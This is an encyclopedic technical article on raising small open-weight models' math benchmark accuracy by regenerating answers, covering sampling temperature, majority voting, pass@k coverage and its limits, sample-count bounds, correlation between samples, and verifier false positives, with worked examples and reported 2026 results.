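# Regenerating answers to raise the math accuracy of small open-weight models: gains, limits and costs

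## Small models, math benchmarks and the ways of asking again

Regenerating an answer means having a language model produce another answer to a problem it has already attempted, in the hope that the answer finally returned is right more often. People often do this with small open-weight models, which have downloadable weights and at most roughly 14 billion parameters. Such models fit on hardware that a student or a small company might own. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 takes up 24 gigabytes of memory in its original form and 7.65 after compression, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Someone already running a model like that can try to improve accuracy by generating extra answers instead of using a bigger machine. Each extra answer requires more computation and, depending on the set-up, may also cost money or add waiting time.

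Regenerating answers to math problems goes back at least to 2021, when Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI sampled many solutions to each problem and had a separately trained model, a verifier, choose among them. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency, also called majority voting, which needs no verifier. It samples several worked solutions from one model and returns the most common final answer.

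### Why one model gives different answers

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and developers usually put the count in the name. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of locally run models, explains that the "4b" in Qwen3:4b stands for roughly four billion. The number in the name can be lower than the total. Gemma 4 E2B has 5 billion parameters, but its developers count only 2.3 billion as "effective" because the rest sit in lookup tables.

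Models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 of them. To continue a text, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 one token has a probability of 70% and its only rival 30%. At T = 0.5 the split becomes about 84 to 16. As T approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 100%, and at exactly zero the software picks the most likely token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same answer on every run, apart from occasional differences due to rounding in the hardware. At any higher temperature, the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities.

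A single different token can change the rest of an answer, because the model uses everything it has written so far as input for the next token. An answer has many tokens where this can happen. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, puts a worked solution at perhaps 300 tokens. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer use far more. The one-billion-parameter math model that Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues present in *Limite 1B* (2026) averages almost 30,000 tokens per problem on the 2026 AIME, a high-school contest.

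Researchers set the temperature to suit the method. Mirzaei used 0 for methods built on a single line of reasoning and 0.7 for those that need varied answers. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, recommends 1.0 for general tasks when Qwen3.5-9B reasons at length, together with two limits that exclude very unlikely tokens from sampling. Methods that rely on repeated sampling need some randomness, because greedy decoding gives the same answer to a prompt every time.

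### Three families of regeneration

In a grade-school-level problem, a bakery bakes 6 trays of 25 rolls and packs them in boxes of 12, and the solver must find how many boxes it needs to hold all the rolls. There are 150 rolls, and 150 / 12 is 12.5, so the bakery needs 13 boxes. The tempting mistakes are to answer 12.5 or to round down to 12.

With independent samples, the user submits only the problem, several times, at a temperature above zero, so no attempt has another in its input. Five samples might end in 13, 12, 13, 12.5 and 13. A selection method then picks one. Majority voting returns 13, while best-of-N returns the sample a scorer ranks highest.

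In revision, the earlier answer goes back into the model's input, alone or with a critique. Suppose the first answer was 12.5. The user asks the model to check its work, the model writes that a bakery cannot use half a box, and the new answer is 13. But if the first answer was already 13, the same request may lead the model to "correct" the rounding and give the wrong answer, 12. The best-known revision methods are Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer over several rounds, and Reflexion, in which it writes notes on what went wrong before it tries again.

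A retry after an error message also includes the earlier attempt in the input, but the new information comes from outside the model. For the bakery problem, the model might write `math.ceil(6 * 25 / 12)` in Python without importing the math library. Python stops with an error, the user's script passes the message back, and the model's second program imports the library and prints 13. A wrong program that runs without an error doesn't trigger a retry. For example, `6 * 25 // 12` rounds down and prints 12.

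### Accuracy, coverage and voting

Single-sample accuracy is the share of problems that a model answers correctly in one attempt. Three of the five samples for the bakery problem are correct, so the estimate for that problem is 60%. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Majority-voting accuracy is the share for which the most common final answer is correct.

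Voting can succeed where greedy decoding fails because many different solutions lead to the same final answer. Greedy decoding follows one solution, while voting counts all the sampled solutions that reach the same answer. The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. If 40% of samples are correct and the wrong answers are spread widely, a vote over enough samples will select the correct answer. But if 45% of samples share one wrong answer, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select that answer.

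Computing coverage requires the answer key. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an upper bound, the accuracy of someone who always picked a correct answer when the samples contained one. Coverage keeps rising with the number of samples after the accuracy of voting has levelled off.

To estimate it, Brown and colleagues use a formula from Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on code generation. Draw N samples, count the c correct ones, and for any k up to N compute

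pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain only wrong answers. In the bakery case N = 5 and c = 3. For k = 2 there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs, and only one of them, 12 with 12.5, has no correct answer in it. So pass@2 = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

The formula with combinations is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true coverage. For k = 1 it reduces to c/N, the ordinary accuracy. For a whole benchmark, coverage is the mean of the formula's values across problems. A more obvious calculation puts the observed 60% into 1 − (1 − 0.6)², which gives 0.84. This method's estimates are too low on average because it lets the same sample fill both places in a pair.

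The gap between these measures can be wide. On the 30 AIME problems of 2024, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 60.0% with one sample and reached 80.0% coverage with eight. The same eight samples averaged 66.2%, which also estimates single-sample accuracy but from more data than the 60.0%. With so few problems, the single-sample figure is uncertain by about nine points either way, so developers tend to average dozens of samples per problem and still label the result "pass@1".

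### The benchmarks and their grading

GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with their verifier work, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set. Like the bakery problem, each takes several steps of arithmetic or simple algebra and has a single integer as its answer.

MATH is harder, with 12,500 competition problems in seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The easiest resemble an introductory middle-school contest and the hardest reach AIME level, according to *When2Think* (2026). MATH-500 is a uniform random sample of 500 of these problems. OpenAI researchers set them aside as a clean test because they had used other problems from the original test set in training data. Answers may be formulas, such as a pair of coordinates containing π, so grading has to recognise equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5.

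The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a contest for strong high-school students, and high scorers go on to the national olympiad. The two exams each year have 30 problems in total, and every answer is an integer from 000 to 999, which makes grading easy and lucky guesses rare. With only 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

On all four, graders usually check only the final answer. The prompt tells the model to put its answer in a LaTeX box, and a program extracts the contents and compares them with the key. Mirzaei's program takes the last box. If there is none, it looks for the words "the answer is", and failing that, it takes the last number in the text. Prignano and colleagues score each answer under three rules: a strict one that accepts only a well-formed final box, a lenient one that recovers answers in the wrong form, and a permissive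 one that accepts the correct value anywhere in the text. The gaps between the three scores show how much of a change comes from formatting. Formatting matters for weak models. In a pilot for *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B boxed an answer in only 28 of 60 attempts at MATH-500 problems. A second attempt that merely adds the missing box would count as a gain in math accuracy.

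### Current scores and the room that is left

By late 2026 the best small models were scoring close to the maximum on the AIME. The table shows single-sample accuracy in percent. The Gemma figures come from Google's report and the rest from Prignano and colleagues. They averaged 32 samples per problem for the models they tested themselves and took three of the Qwen3.5-4B scores from published results. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The Apex Shortlist and BeyondAIME contain harder contest-style problems, and ArXivMath consists of research-level questions drawn from recent papers.

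| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | BeyondAIME | Apex Shortlist | ArXivMath May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | 1B | 94.0 | 83.6 | 74.3 | 50.8 | 25.1 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2B | 90.2 | 67.8 | 60.6 | 26.9 | 21.8 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 93.9 | 79.0 | 72.0 | 46.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 89.7 | 72.9 | 61.3 | 32.5 | 26.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 7B | 69.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
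| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 90.4 | 70.4 | 65.6 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3B effective | 37.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5B effective | 42.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 77.5 | – | – | – | – |

Model size does not predict these scores well. Limite 1B and VibeThinker-3B beat general-purpose models several times larger on the contest problems. Their developers concentrated on reasoning that a program can check.

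Reports sometimes give different scores for the same model. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3.5-4B at 84.0 on AIME 2026, nearly six points below the figure in the table, though both teams took the number from elsewhere. The scores for HMMT February 2025 are much closer, with 74.0 reported by Qwen itself and 73.8 and 74.6 in the other two reports. A difference of a few points between two published AIME scores is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy, and a claimed gain from regeneration needs a baseline from the same set-up.

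The room for improvement depends on the model as well as the benchmark. For Limite 1B, a perfect regeneration method could add six points on AIME 2026 (fewer than two problems), about 49 on the Apex Shortlist and about 75 on ArXivMath. GSM8K and MATH-500 no longer separate the stronger models, and all three 2026 developers' reports leave them out of the headline scores. Even Qwen3-4B, from the generation before Qwen3.5, scores 90.9 on MATH-500 in *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026). But a high score on these tests does not mean that a model's arithmetic is dependable. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models with over 95% on GSM8K scored below 75% on elementary tasks such as adding or sorting lists of numbers.

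Even where a benchmark leaves room for improvement, sampling may not be able to use it, because a vote can only help on problems that the model solves some of the time. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* reports that Llama-3.2-1B failed 58 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in all four of its attempts, so a vote could help on two at most. It failed 345 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 as consistently. Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning switched off, failed all four attempts on 38 of the 60 AIME problems but on only 36 of the 500. MATH-500 is still a useful test for models like these, and much of the research on regeneration used them. Brown and colleagues sampled from Llama 3 8B, and Mirzaei from Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A model that already scores 94 on AIME 2026 could not match a ten-point gain from one of those experiments.

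## How accuracy changes as more answers are sampled and voted on

The gap that opens between coverage and voting accuracy is a matter of arithmetic, and a single problem is enough to show why.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability p on each sample. All n samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one correct sample is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sample independently has a probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct approaches 1 as n grows, for any p above zero. With p = 0.2, this chance is 20% after one sample, 67% after five and 97% after 16. It doesn't depend on which wrong answers the other samples give.

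Let p(a) be the probability that a sample ends in the answer a. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches p(a) as more samples are drawn, so with enough samples the winner is the answer with the largest p(a), called the mode. The vote's accuracy on a problem therefore approaches 1 if the mode is correct and 0 if it is wrong, even when coverage on that problem approaches 1. Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling.

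Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* that adding votes can lower accuracy. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model than the ones considered here, on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The answer to problem 3 is 4, but the model produced 2 more often. As the number of votes rose towards 30, accuracy on that problem fell steadily, while accuracy on the other two rose and then levelled off.

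A vote needs at least three samples to change accuracy. If two samples agree, voting changes nothing, and if they disagree, the software has to pick one at random. When each sample is correct with probability p, the accuracy of a two-sample vote is p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p, the same as for a single sample.

### A benchmark with three kinds of problem

Real benchmarks mix problems on which the vote improves with problems on which it gets worse. An invented one shows how the two combine:

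- Half of the problems are easy. The correct answer has probability 0.8.
- In 20% of the problems, the scattered ones, the correct answer has probability only 0.4, but the wrong answers are so varied that no two samples share one.
- The remaining 30% are traps. The correct answer has probability 0.2 and one particular wrong answer has 0.5.

On the easy problems and the traps, all other wrong answers are as varied as on the scattered problems. Single-sample accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.54. The table gives voting results in percent, with ties broken at random, and coverage for comparison.

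| Samples | Vote on easy problems | Vote on scattered problems | Vote on traps | Vote on whole benchmark | Coverage on whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 54 | 54 |
| 4 | 98 | 61 | 18 | 67 | 85 |
| 10 | 100 | 96 | 12 | 73 | 97 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 72 | 99 |
| 64 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 100 |

With many samples, voting adds 10 points on the easy problems and 12 on the scattered ones but loses 6 on the traps, for a net gain of 16. The scattered problems contribute the most per problem, although the model gets them wrong more often than right. Accuracy peaks at around ten samples and then declines slightly, because the gains come sooner than the last of the losses. On a benchmark made up mostly of traps, voting would lower accuracy from the start, as it does on some hard science questions.

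Coverage also depends on the mix of problems. After four samples it is 85%, whereas putting the average accuracy of 54% into the single-problem formula gives 1 − 0.46⁴, or 96%. Coverage is lower than the formula predicts because extra samples mostly go to problems that the model has already solved, and many of the others are much harder than the average suggests.

### How many samples a vote needs

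How fast a vote settles on an answer depends on the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. Let the correct answer have probability p and its closest rival q, and assume the gap Δ = p − q is positive. Each sample scores +1 if it is correct, −1 if it gives the rival answer and 0 otherwise. After n samples, the total is the correct answer's lead over the rival, and its expected value is nΔ. The rival ties or wins only if the total falls at least nΔ below that value.

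Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often this can happen. For n independent scores between −1 and +1, the chance that the total falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−t²/(2n)). Setting t = nΔ gives

P(the correct answer fails to beat the rival) ≤ exp(−nΔ²/2)

With several rival answers, the chance of losing to any of them is at most the sum of the separate bounds. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, express the bound as a number of samples, showing that a vote needs at most 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² to be right with probability 1 − δ. They also prove that the hardest cases need at least about 1/Δ² samples.

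Because the lead is squared in the formula, close contests require many more samples. A lead of 0.3 needs 67 samples to guarantee 95% reliability, while a lead of 0.05 needs about 2,400. The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives much lower figures. If the correct answer has probability 0.30 and the rival 0.25, roughly 600 samples give the correct answer a 95% chance of winning the vote. On the same problem, only nine samples are needed for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

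By symmetry, the same bound applies when the wrong answer leads, where it limits the chance that the correct answer ties or wins the vote. On the trap problems, the wrong answer leads by 0.3. With 16 samples, the bound puts this chance at no more than 49%, and the actual rate in the table is 7%.

### Llama 3 8B with 10,000 samples per problem

Brown and colleagues made the best-known measurement of the gap in 2024. They drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 randomly chosen MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44%, or 126 of the 128 problems, at 10,000 samples.

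They then tried three ways of choosing a final answer without the answer key. One was plain majority voting. The other two used a reward model, a separately trained model that scores answers, either to pick the top-scoring sample or to weight the votes. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. With a hundred times as many samples, the best result rose from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem out of 128, while coverage rose by more than 15 points.

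The first hundred samples had raised accuracy much more. Bay and Yearick reanalysed the same samples and found a single-sample accuracy of 27% on these problems, so choosing among them had already added about 13 points. On GSM8K, where the model starts at 77%, they found that voting levelled off at 87% while coverage reached 100%. Llama 3 8B is an old model, and its scores are a poor guide to what a current 8-billion-parameter model can do, but the shape of the curves follows from the arithmetic above and doesn't depend on the model's age.

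Brown and colleagues did not report how the wrong answers were distributed, though this would help to explain the plateau. Bay and Yearick examined this distribution in a different set of samples, published by researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The set contains 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.8. Single-sample accuracy was about 27%. Coverage reached 88%, while voting accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples.

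The correct answer had more than half of the votes on only 20% of the problems. So more than half of the vote's successes, 25 of the 45 percentage points, came from problems like the scattered ones above, which the model usually gets wrong but with many different wrong answers. Bay and Yearick measure this variety with an effective number of answers, 1/Σp(a)², which equals m when m answers are equally likely. The median was about 13. They suggest it as a guide to how many samples a vote can use, but it is a rough guide because the number of samples a vote needs to settle depends on the gap between the top two answers, which can differ greatly between problems with the same effective number.

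### Why coverage follows a power law

For a single problem, the chance of having no correct sample shrinks by a constant factor with each new one. At p = 0.2, about three more samples halve it, however many came before. Coverage of a whole benchmark rises far more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks they could fit it with

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where c is the coverage with k samples and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. Taking logarithms gives log c ≈ a·k^b, a power law in the number of samples. Once coverage is high, log c is close to −(1 − c), so the share of unsolved problems itself falls as a power of k.

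Differences in difficulty between problems explain why the average chance of having no correct sample can follow a power law, even though that chance falls exponentially for each problem. If a model's success rates p on a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all n samples are wrong is the integral of (1 − p)^n over that range, which is 1/(n + 1). When n is large, nearly all the unsolved problems have success rates of about 1/n or below.

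Bay and Yearick generalise this with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The smaller its parameter α, the more problems have success rates near zero. The unsolved share then falls in proportion to n^(−α), and halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples. They credit the underlying idea to Schaeffer, Kazdan and their colleagues.

For Llama 3 8B on MATH, the unsolved share fell from 17.1% to 1.56% as the number of samples grew a hundredfold. These two figures put the exponent at roughly 0.52. At that rate, halving the unsolved share takes nearly four times as many samples.

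The fit describes past data and has exceptions. It was poor for the same model on MiniF2F, a set of problems that require formal proofs. And if a model has no chance of solving some problems, coverage levels off below 100% however many samples are drawn. Within a model family, though, Brown and colleagues found that the curves had similar shapes. Raising coverage from one level to another took about the same multiple of samples for a small model as for a large one, but the small model needed more samples to reach the first level.

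### Lucky guesses

Some of the growth in coverage has little to do with mathematics. In the most extreme case in Brown and colleagues' data, Pythia-160M, a tiny model from 2023, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and reached 57% coverage with 10,000.

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) suspected that many of these successes were luck. Answers to MATH problems are often small whole numbers, so a long enough list of common answers will contain the right one. To test this, they ignored the problem text and guessed the k most frequent answers in the MATH training set, counting a problem as solved if any guess was correct. These guesses had higher coverage than every Pythia model they tested, including the largest, with 12 billion parameters.

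They also read ten of Pythia-12B's solutions that ended in the correct answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one, about two people cycling towards each other, the model wrote 10 = 4x, concluded that x = 5, and was marked correct because the answer happens to be 5.

Stronger models do better than the list, but guessing still accounts for much of their coverage. With 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97%, while the list alone reached 73%. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 blind guesses from the list reached 91%, only six points less than the model alone.

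Brown and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection and checked the reasoning in 105 correct GSM8K solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Over 90% were valid. On problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, they read 15 solutions, of which 11 were valid, one was invalid, and three belonged to a problem whose answer key was wrong. This is good evidence that a capable model's rare correct answers on GSM8K usually come from valid reasoning. It doesn't establish the same for MATH, where the problems are harder and the model might reach the right answer once in a thousand samples.

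The objection is strongest when there are many more attempts than plausible answers. On the AIME, 1,000 attempts are enough to list every possible answer, but 16 blind guesses would rarely include the right one. Voting is much less affected, since an answer that turns up by luck once in 1,000 samples won't win.

### Voting from 1 to 16 samples with Qwen2.5

Most people who run a small model will draw only a handful of samples. Mirzaei tested this range in 2026 with the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, compressed to 8 bits per parameter. Each model answered the same 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, generating a pool of 16 samples per question with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer.

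The same pool of 16 samples can be used to estimate accuracy for every vote size up to 16. To estimate the accuracy of a four-sample vote, for example, the analysis program draws four samples from the pool, takes the most common answer, repeats this 200 times and averages the results. Mirzaei did this for 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 samples. The estimate for 16 is the least stable, because there is only one way to draw 16 samples from the pool.

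The table shows accuracy in percent. The figures for eight samples are approximate because Mirzaei reports the accuracy of voting with the same number of tokens as another method uses, which is almost exactly eight samples' worth.

| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | 1 sample | About 8 samples | 16 samples | Gain over 1 sample | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 72.0 | 70.1 | 79.1 | 80.9 | 10.8 | 8.9 |
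| GSM8K | 3B | 83.3 | 84.4 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.7 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| MATH-500 | 1.5B | 47.3 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 55.8 | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | 3B | 61.3 | 55.7 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 13.6 | 8.0 |
| MATH-500 | 7B | 66.7 | 67.9 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 6.5 | 7.7 |

Voting improved accuracy in all six cases. Eight samples gave at least three quarters of the improvement that 16 gave, and usually around 90%. On MATH-500, the three models reached 52.3%, 63.7% and 73.0% with about five samples. For the smallest model, going from eight samples to 16 doubled the tokens generated per MATH-500 question, from about 4,300 to 8,600, and raised accuracy by one point.

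The measured gain from voting depends on the baseline. On MATH-500, the 3B model scored 55.7% with one random sample and 61.3% with greedy decoding, so voting over 16 samples added 13.6 points to the first score and 8.0 to the second. The 7B model seems to benefit only half as much as the 3B model when the baseline is a single random sample, but all three models gain nearly the same amount over greedy decoding (8.5, 8.0 and 7.7 points). The greedy baseline is the relevant one for someone who already runs a model at temperature zero.

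However, greedy decoding isn't reliably better than a single sample. It scored higher in three of the six cases and lower in the other three. Only the 5.7-point difference for the 3B model on MATH-500 was statistically distinguishable from zero, and some of that may be chance.

Another part of the MATH-500 gain comes from the token limit. Long solutions hit the 1,024-token limit before reaching a final answer, and the grader counts them as wrong. Methods that produced only one answer lost 10% or more of their answers this way. Methods that drew several samples lost well under 1%, because some samples nearly always finished. A higher limit would probably raise the single-sample score and narrow the gap. On GSM8K every answer was readable, so the limit can't explain the gains there.

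Mirzaei generated eight new samples per question for a separate test, in which the models judged their own samples instead of counting them. A plain vote over the new samples scored 58.0%, 69.3% and 72.7% on MATH-500, compared with 54.8%, 66.1% and 73.7% in the table. The models and questions were the same, so these differences suggest that a single run of an eight-sample vote can land about three points from its average. Variation of that size doesn't change the broad pattern, but the 3.2 points that the 3B model appears to gain between eight and 16 samples may be noise.

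### Correlated samples and unequal problems

A common explanation for the plateau is that samples from one model are not independent: they share the model's blind spots, so 16 votes are really worth only a few. The usual formula for this is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two samples' results, counting correct as 1 and wrong as 0. It comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s to allow for the fact that people in the same household tend to resemble one another.

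The derivation is short. Let each of n samples be correct with probability s. Each result then has variance s(1 − s), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs has covariance ρs(1 − s). Adding these up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s(1 − s) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the samples were independent, the variance of their average would be s(1 − s)/n. The correlated samples therefore give as much information about the average as n_eff independent ones. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1, correlated samples never give more information than ten independent ones, however many are drawn.

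The formula for effective sample size applies to estimating an average from correlated samples. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, a report on a contest with olympiad-level problems, applies it to voting and calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 amount to 2.6 "effective votes". Such a calculation can be badly wrong if ρ comes from a whole benchmark, because differences in difficulty between problems create a correlation even when the samples for each problem are independent.

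The invented benchmark with its easy, scattered and trap problems shows how. Every sample there is independent of the others by construction. But if one sample for a randomly chosen problem is correct, the problem is more likely to be an easy one, and so a second sample is more likely to be correct too. The variance of the success rates is

0.5 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.2² − 0.54² = 0.0724

Dividing by 0.54 × 0.46 gives ρ = 0.29, and the formula then makes 16 samples equivalent to 3.0. This equivalence doesn't hold for votes, because a 16-sample vote scores 72% on this benchmark, while a three-sample vote scores 62%.

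Bay and Yearick measured the two kinds of correlation separately. The correlation due to difficulty was between 0.41 and 0.61 in Brown and colleagues' samples from the two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and MATH. To measure dependence between samples of the same problem, they used the Llama-3.2-1B data, which consist of five separate sessions. If samples within a session were dependent, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance allows. After they subtracted the expected random variation, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007.

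A value near zero is expected because, when the prompt and settings stay the same, the software draws every sample from the same probabilities with fresh random numbers. Those probabilities already include the shared blind spots. On a trap problem, half of the samples end in the same wrong answer because each has a 50% chance of doing so.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this idea on wrong majorities. They ran five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, the smallest with 9 billion parameters, on AIME problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Each model answered every question in four runs of 32 samples. They predicted how strongly the samples in one run would agree on a wrong answer by simulating independent draws from the answer frequencies in the question's other runs. The simulation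 reproduced nearly all of the observed agreement for every model on both benchmarks.

In older data from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the same method explained only 59 to 78% of the agreement on AIME problems. Those data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, so the answer frequencies probably differed from run to run. The lower share could come from that variation, from a difference between the models, or from both.

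The difficulty correlation does matter for measuring a model's accuracy. At ρ = 0.5, the effective number of samples per problem, n_eff, can't exceed 2. Even thousands of samples for each of 100 problems therefore estimate accuracy on problems of that kind no more precisely than one sample for each of 200 problems, so adding problems helps far more than adding samples. Repeated sampling still helps measure accuracy on one fixed set, such as a single year's AIME, because the difficulty of the problems is then fixed.

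### A correlation estimate that cannot vary

Nitarach gave different samples different instructions, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, to make their votes less alike. This did not help. To explain why, Nitarach estimated the correlation between samples on each problem and found it negative in all 19 cases where it could be calculated. Nitarach concludes that sampling at a high temperature had already removed any correlation, so varied prompts had nothing left to improve. Bay and Yearick cite that conclusion in passing.

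The estimates can't support it. For a problem with N samples, of which v are correct, the formula is

ρ̂ = [ v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p̂² ] / [ p̂(1 − p̂) ], with p̂ = v/N

The first term is the share of pairs in which both samples are correct. Subtracting p̂² is meant to remove the share that independent samples would produce. Taking out a factor of v/N, the numerator becomes

(v/N) · [ (v − 1)/(N − 1) − v/N ]

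Over a common denominator, the bracket is [N(v − 1) − v(N − 1)] / [N(N − 1)], which simplifies to −(N − v) / [N(N − 1)]. Since (N − v)/N is 1 − p̂, the whole numerator equals

−p̂(1 − p̂) / (N − 1)

Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves

ρ̂ = −1 / (N − 1)

The number of correct samples cancels out of the formula, so the estimate depends only on how many samples are drawn. It is −0.5 for three samples, −0.25 for five, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for 16, which are the values in the report. When all samples are correct or all are wrong, the formula divides zero by zero, and Nitarach left those problems out. Nitarach noticed that −0.5 is the lowest possible value for three samples, but it is also the only possible value.

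The formula is flawed because it uses the same N samples for both terms. Removing one correct sample from a set with v correct ones leaves v − 1 correct among the remaining N − 1, which is a smaller share than v/N. The formula measures only this effect of drawing without replacement. Detecting real dependence requires information from outside the set, such as the repeated sessions that Bay and Yearick used.

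The conclusion that samples of one problem are nearly uncorrelated is probably still right, for the reasons given above, but it doesn't explain why varied prompts failed. A different prompt changes the probabilities of the answers, and it helps a vote only if it makes the correct answer the most common one on more problems than before. Nitarach's prompts did not reliably do that. This result comes from contest scores, which the faulty estimator does not affect.

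## Choosing among answers with a checker or a scoring model

When a vote picks a wrong answer, a selector that examines the samples instead of counting them could still find a correct one. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the possible gain with only four samples per problem, drawn from open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. On problems built from GSM8K, voting scored 88.5%, while 94.5% of problems had at least one correct sample. On problems built from MATH-500, the figures were 56.4% and 68.8%. A perfect selector would have added 6 and 12.4 points without drawing another sample.

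### Exact checks

A program can check some answers by calculation. In the bakery problem, 13 boxes hold 156 rolls and 12 boxes hold only 144, so 13 is the fewest boxes that will hold all 150. A check like this tests the final answer against the problem's conditions, returns pass or fail, and takes far less computation than generating a sample.

The conditions that a checker tests can be difficult to write. A model that translates the problem into code may misread it in the same way as when it wrote the solution. A check may also cover only part of the question. For example, if the question asks for the larger root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, substitution accepts both 2 and 3. Many contest problems ask for a count or a probability, so there is no equation to substitute into, although a program can sometimes go through all the cases.

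Proof checkers such as Lean read a proof written in a formal language and accept it only if every step follows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) class them as oracle verifiers, which never accept a wrong proof, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. With such a verifier, the software can keep sampling until a proof passes, and accuracy equals coverage. If the verifier sometimes rejects a correct proof, the only loss is the extra sampling. But a proof checker establishes only the formal statement. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* that someone still has to check that statement against the original problem. The checker is inexpensive to run, so the main expense is getting a small model to write formal proofs at all.

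### What a verifier's mistakes do

Most math answers come with no exact check, and the verifiers that people use instead sometimes accept a wrong answer, which is called a false positive. Suppose that 5% of a model's samples for a problem are correct, and that a verifier accepts 90% of correct samples and 10% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct | accepted) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

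Out of 1,000 samples, 50 are correct. The verifier accepts 45 of these and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. So only about a third of the 140 accepted answers are right, even though the verifier classifies 90% of the samples correctly.

Drawing 10,000 samples gives 450 correct and 950 wrong acceptances, in the same proportion. Software that samples until the first acceptance needs about seven samples on average, and the answer it returns has a 32% chance of being right, whether it was accepted on the second attempt or the fiftieth. More samples raise the chance that some answer is accepted without making an accepted answer more likely to be right. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that false positives limit the accuracy resampling can reach at any budget.

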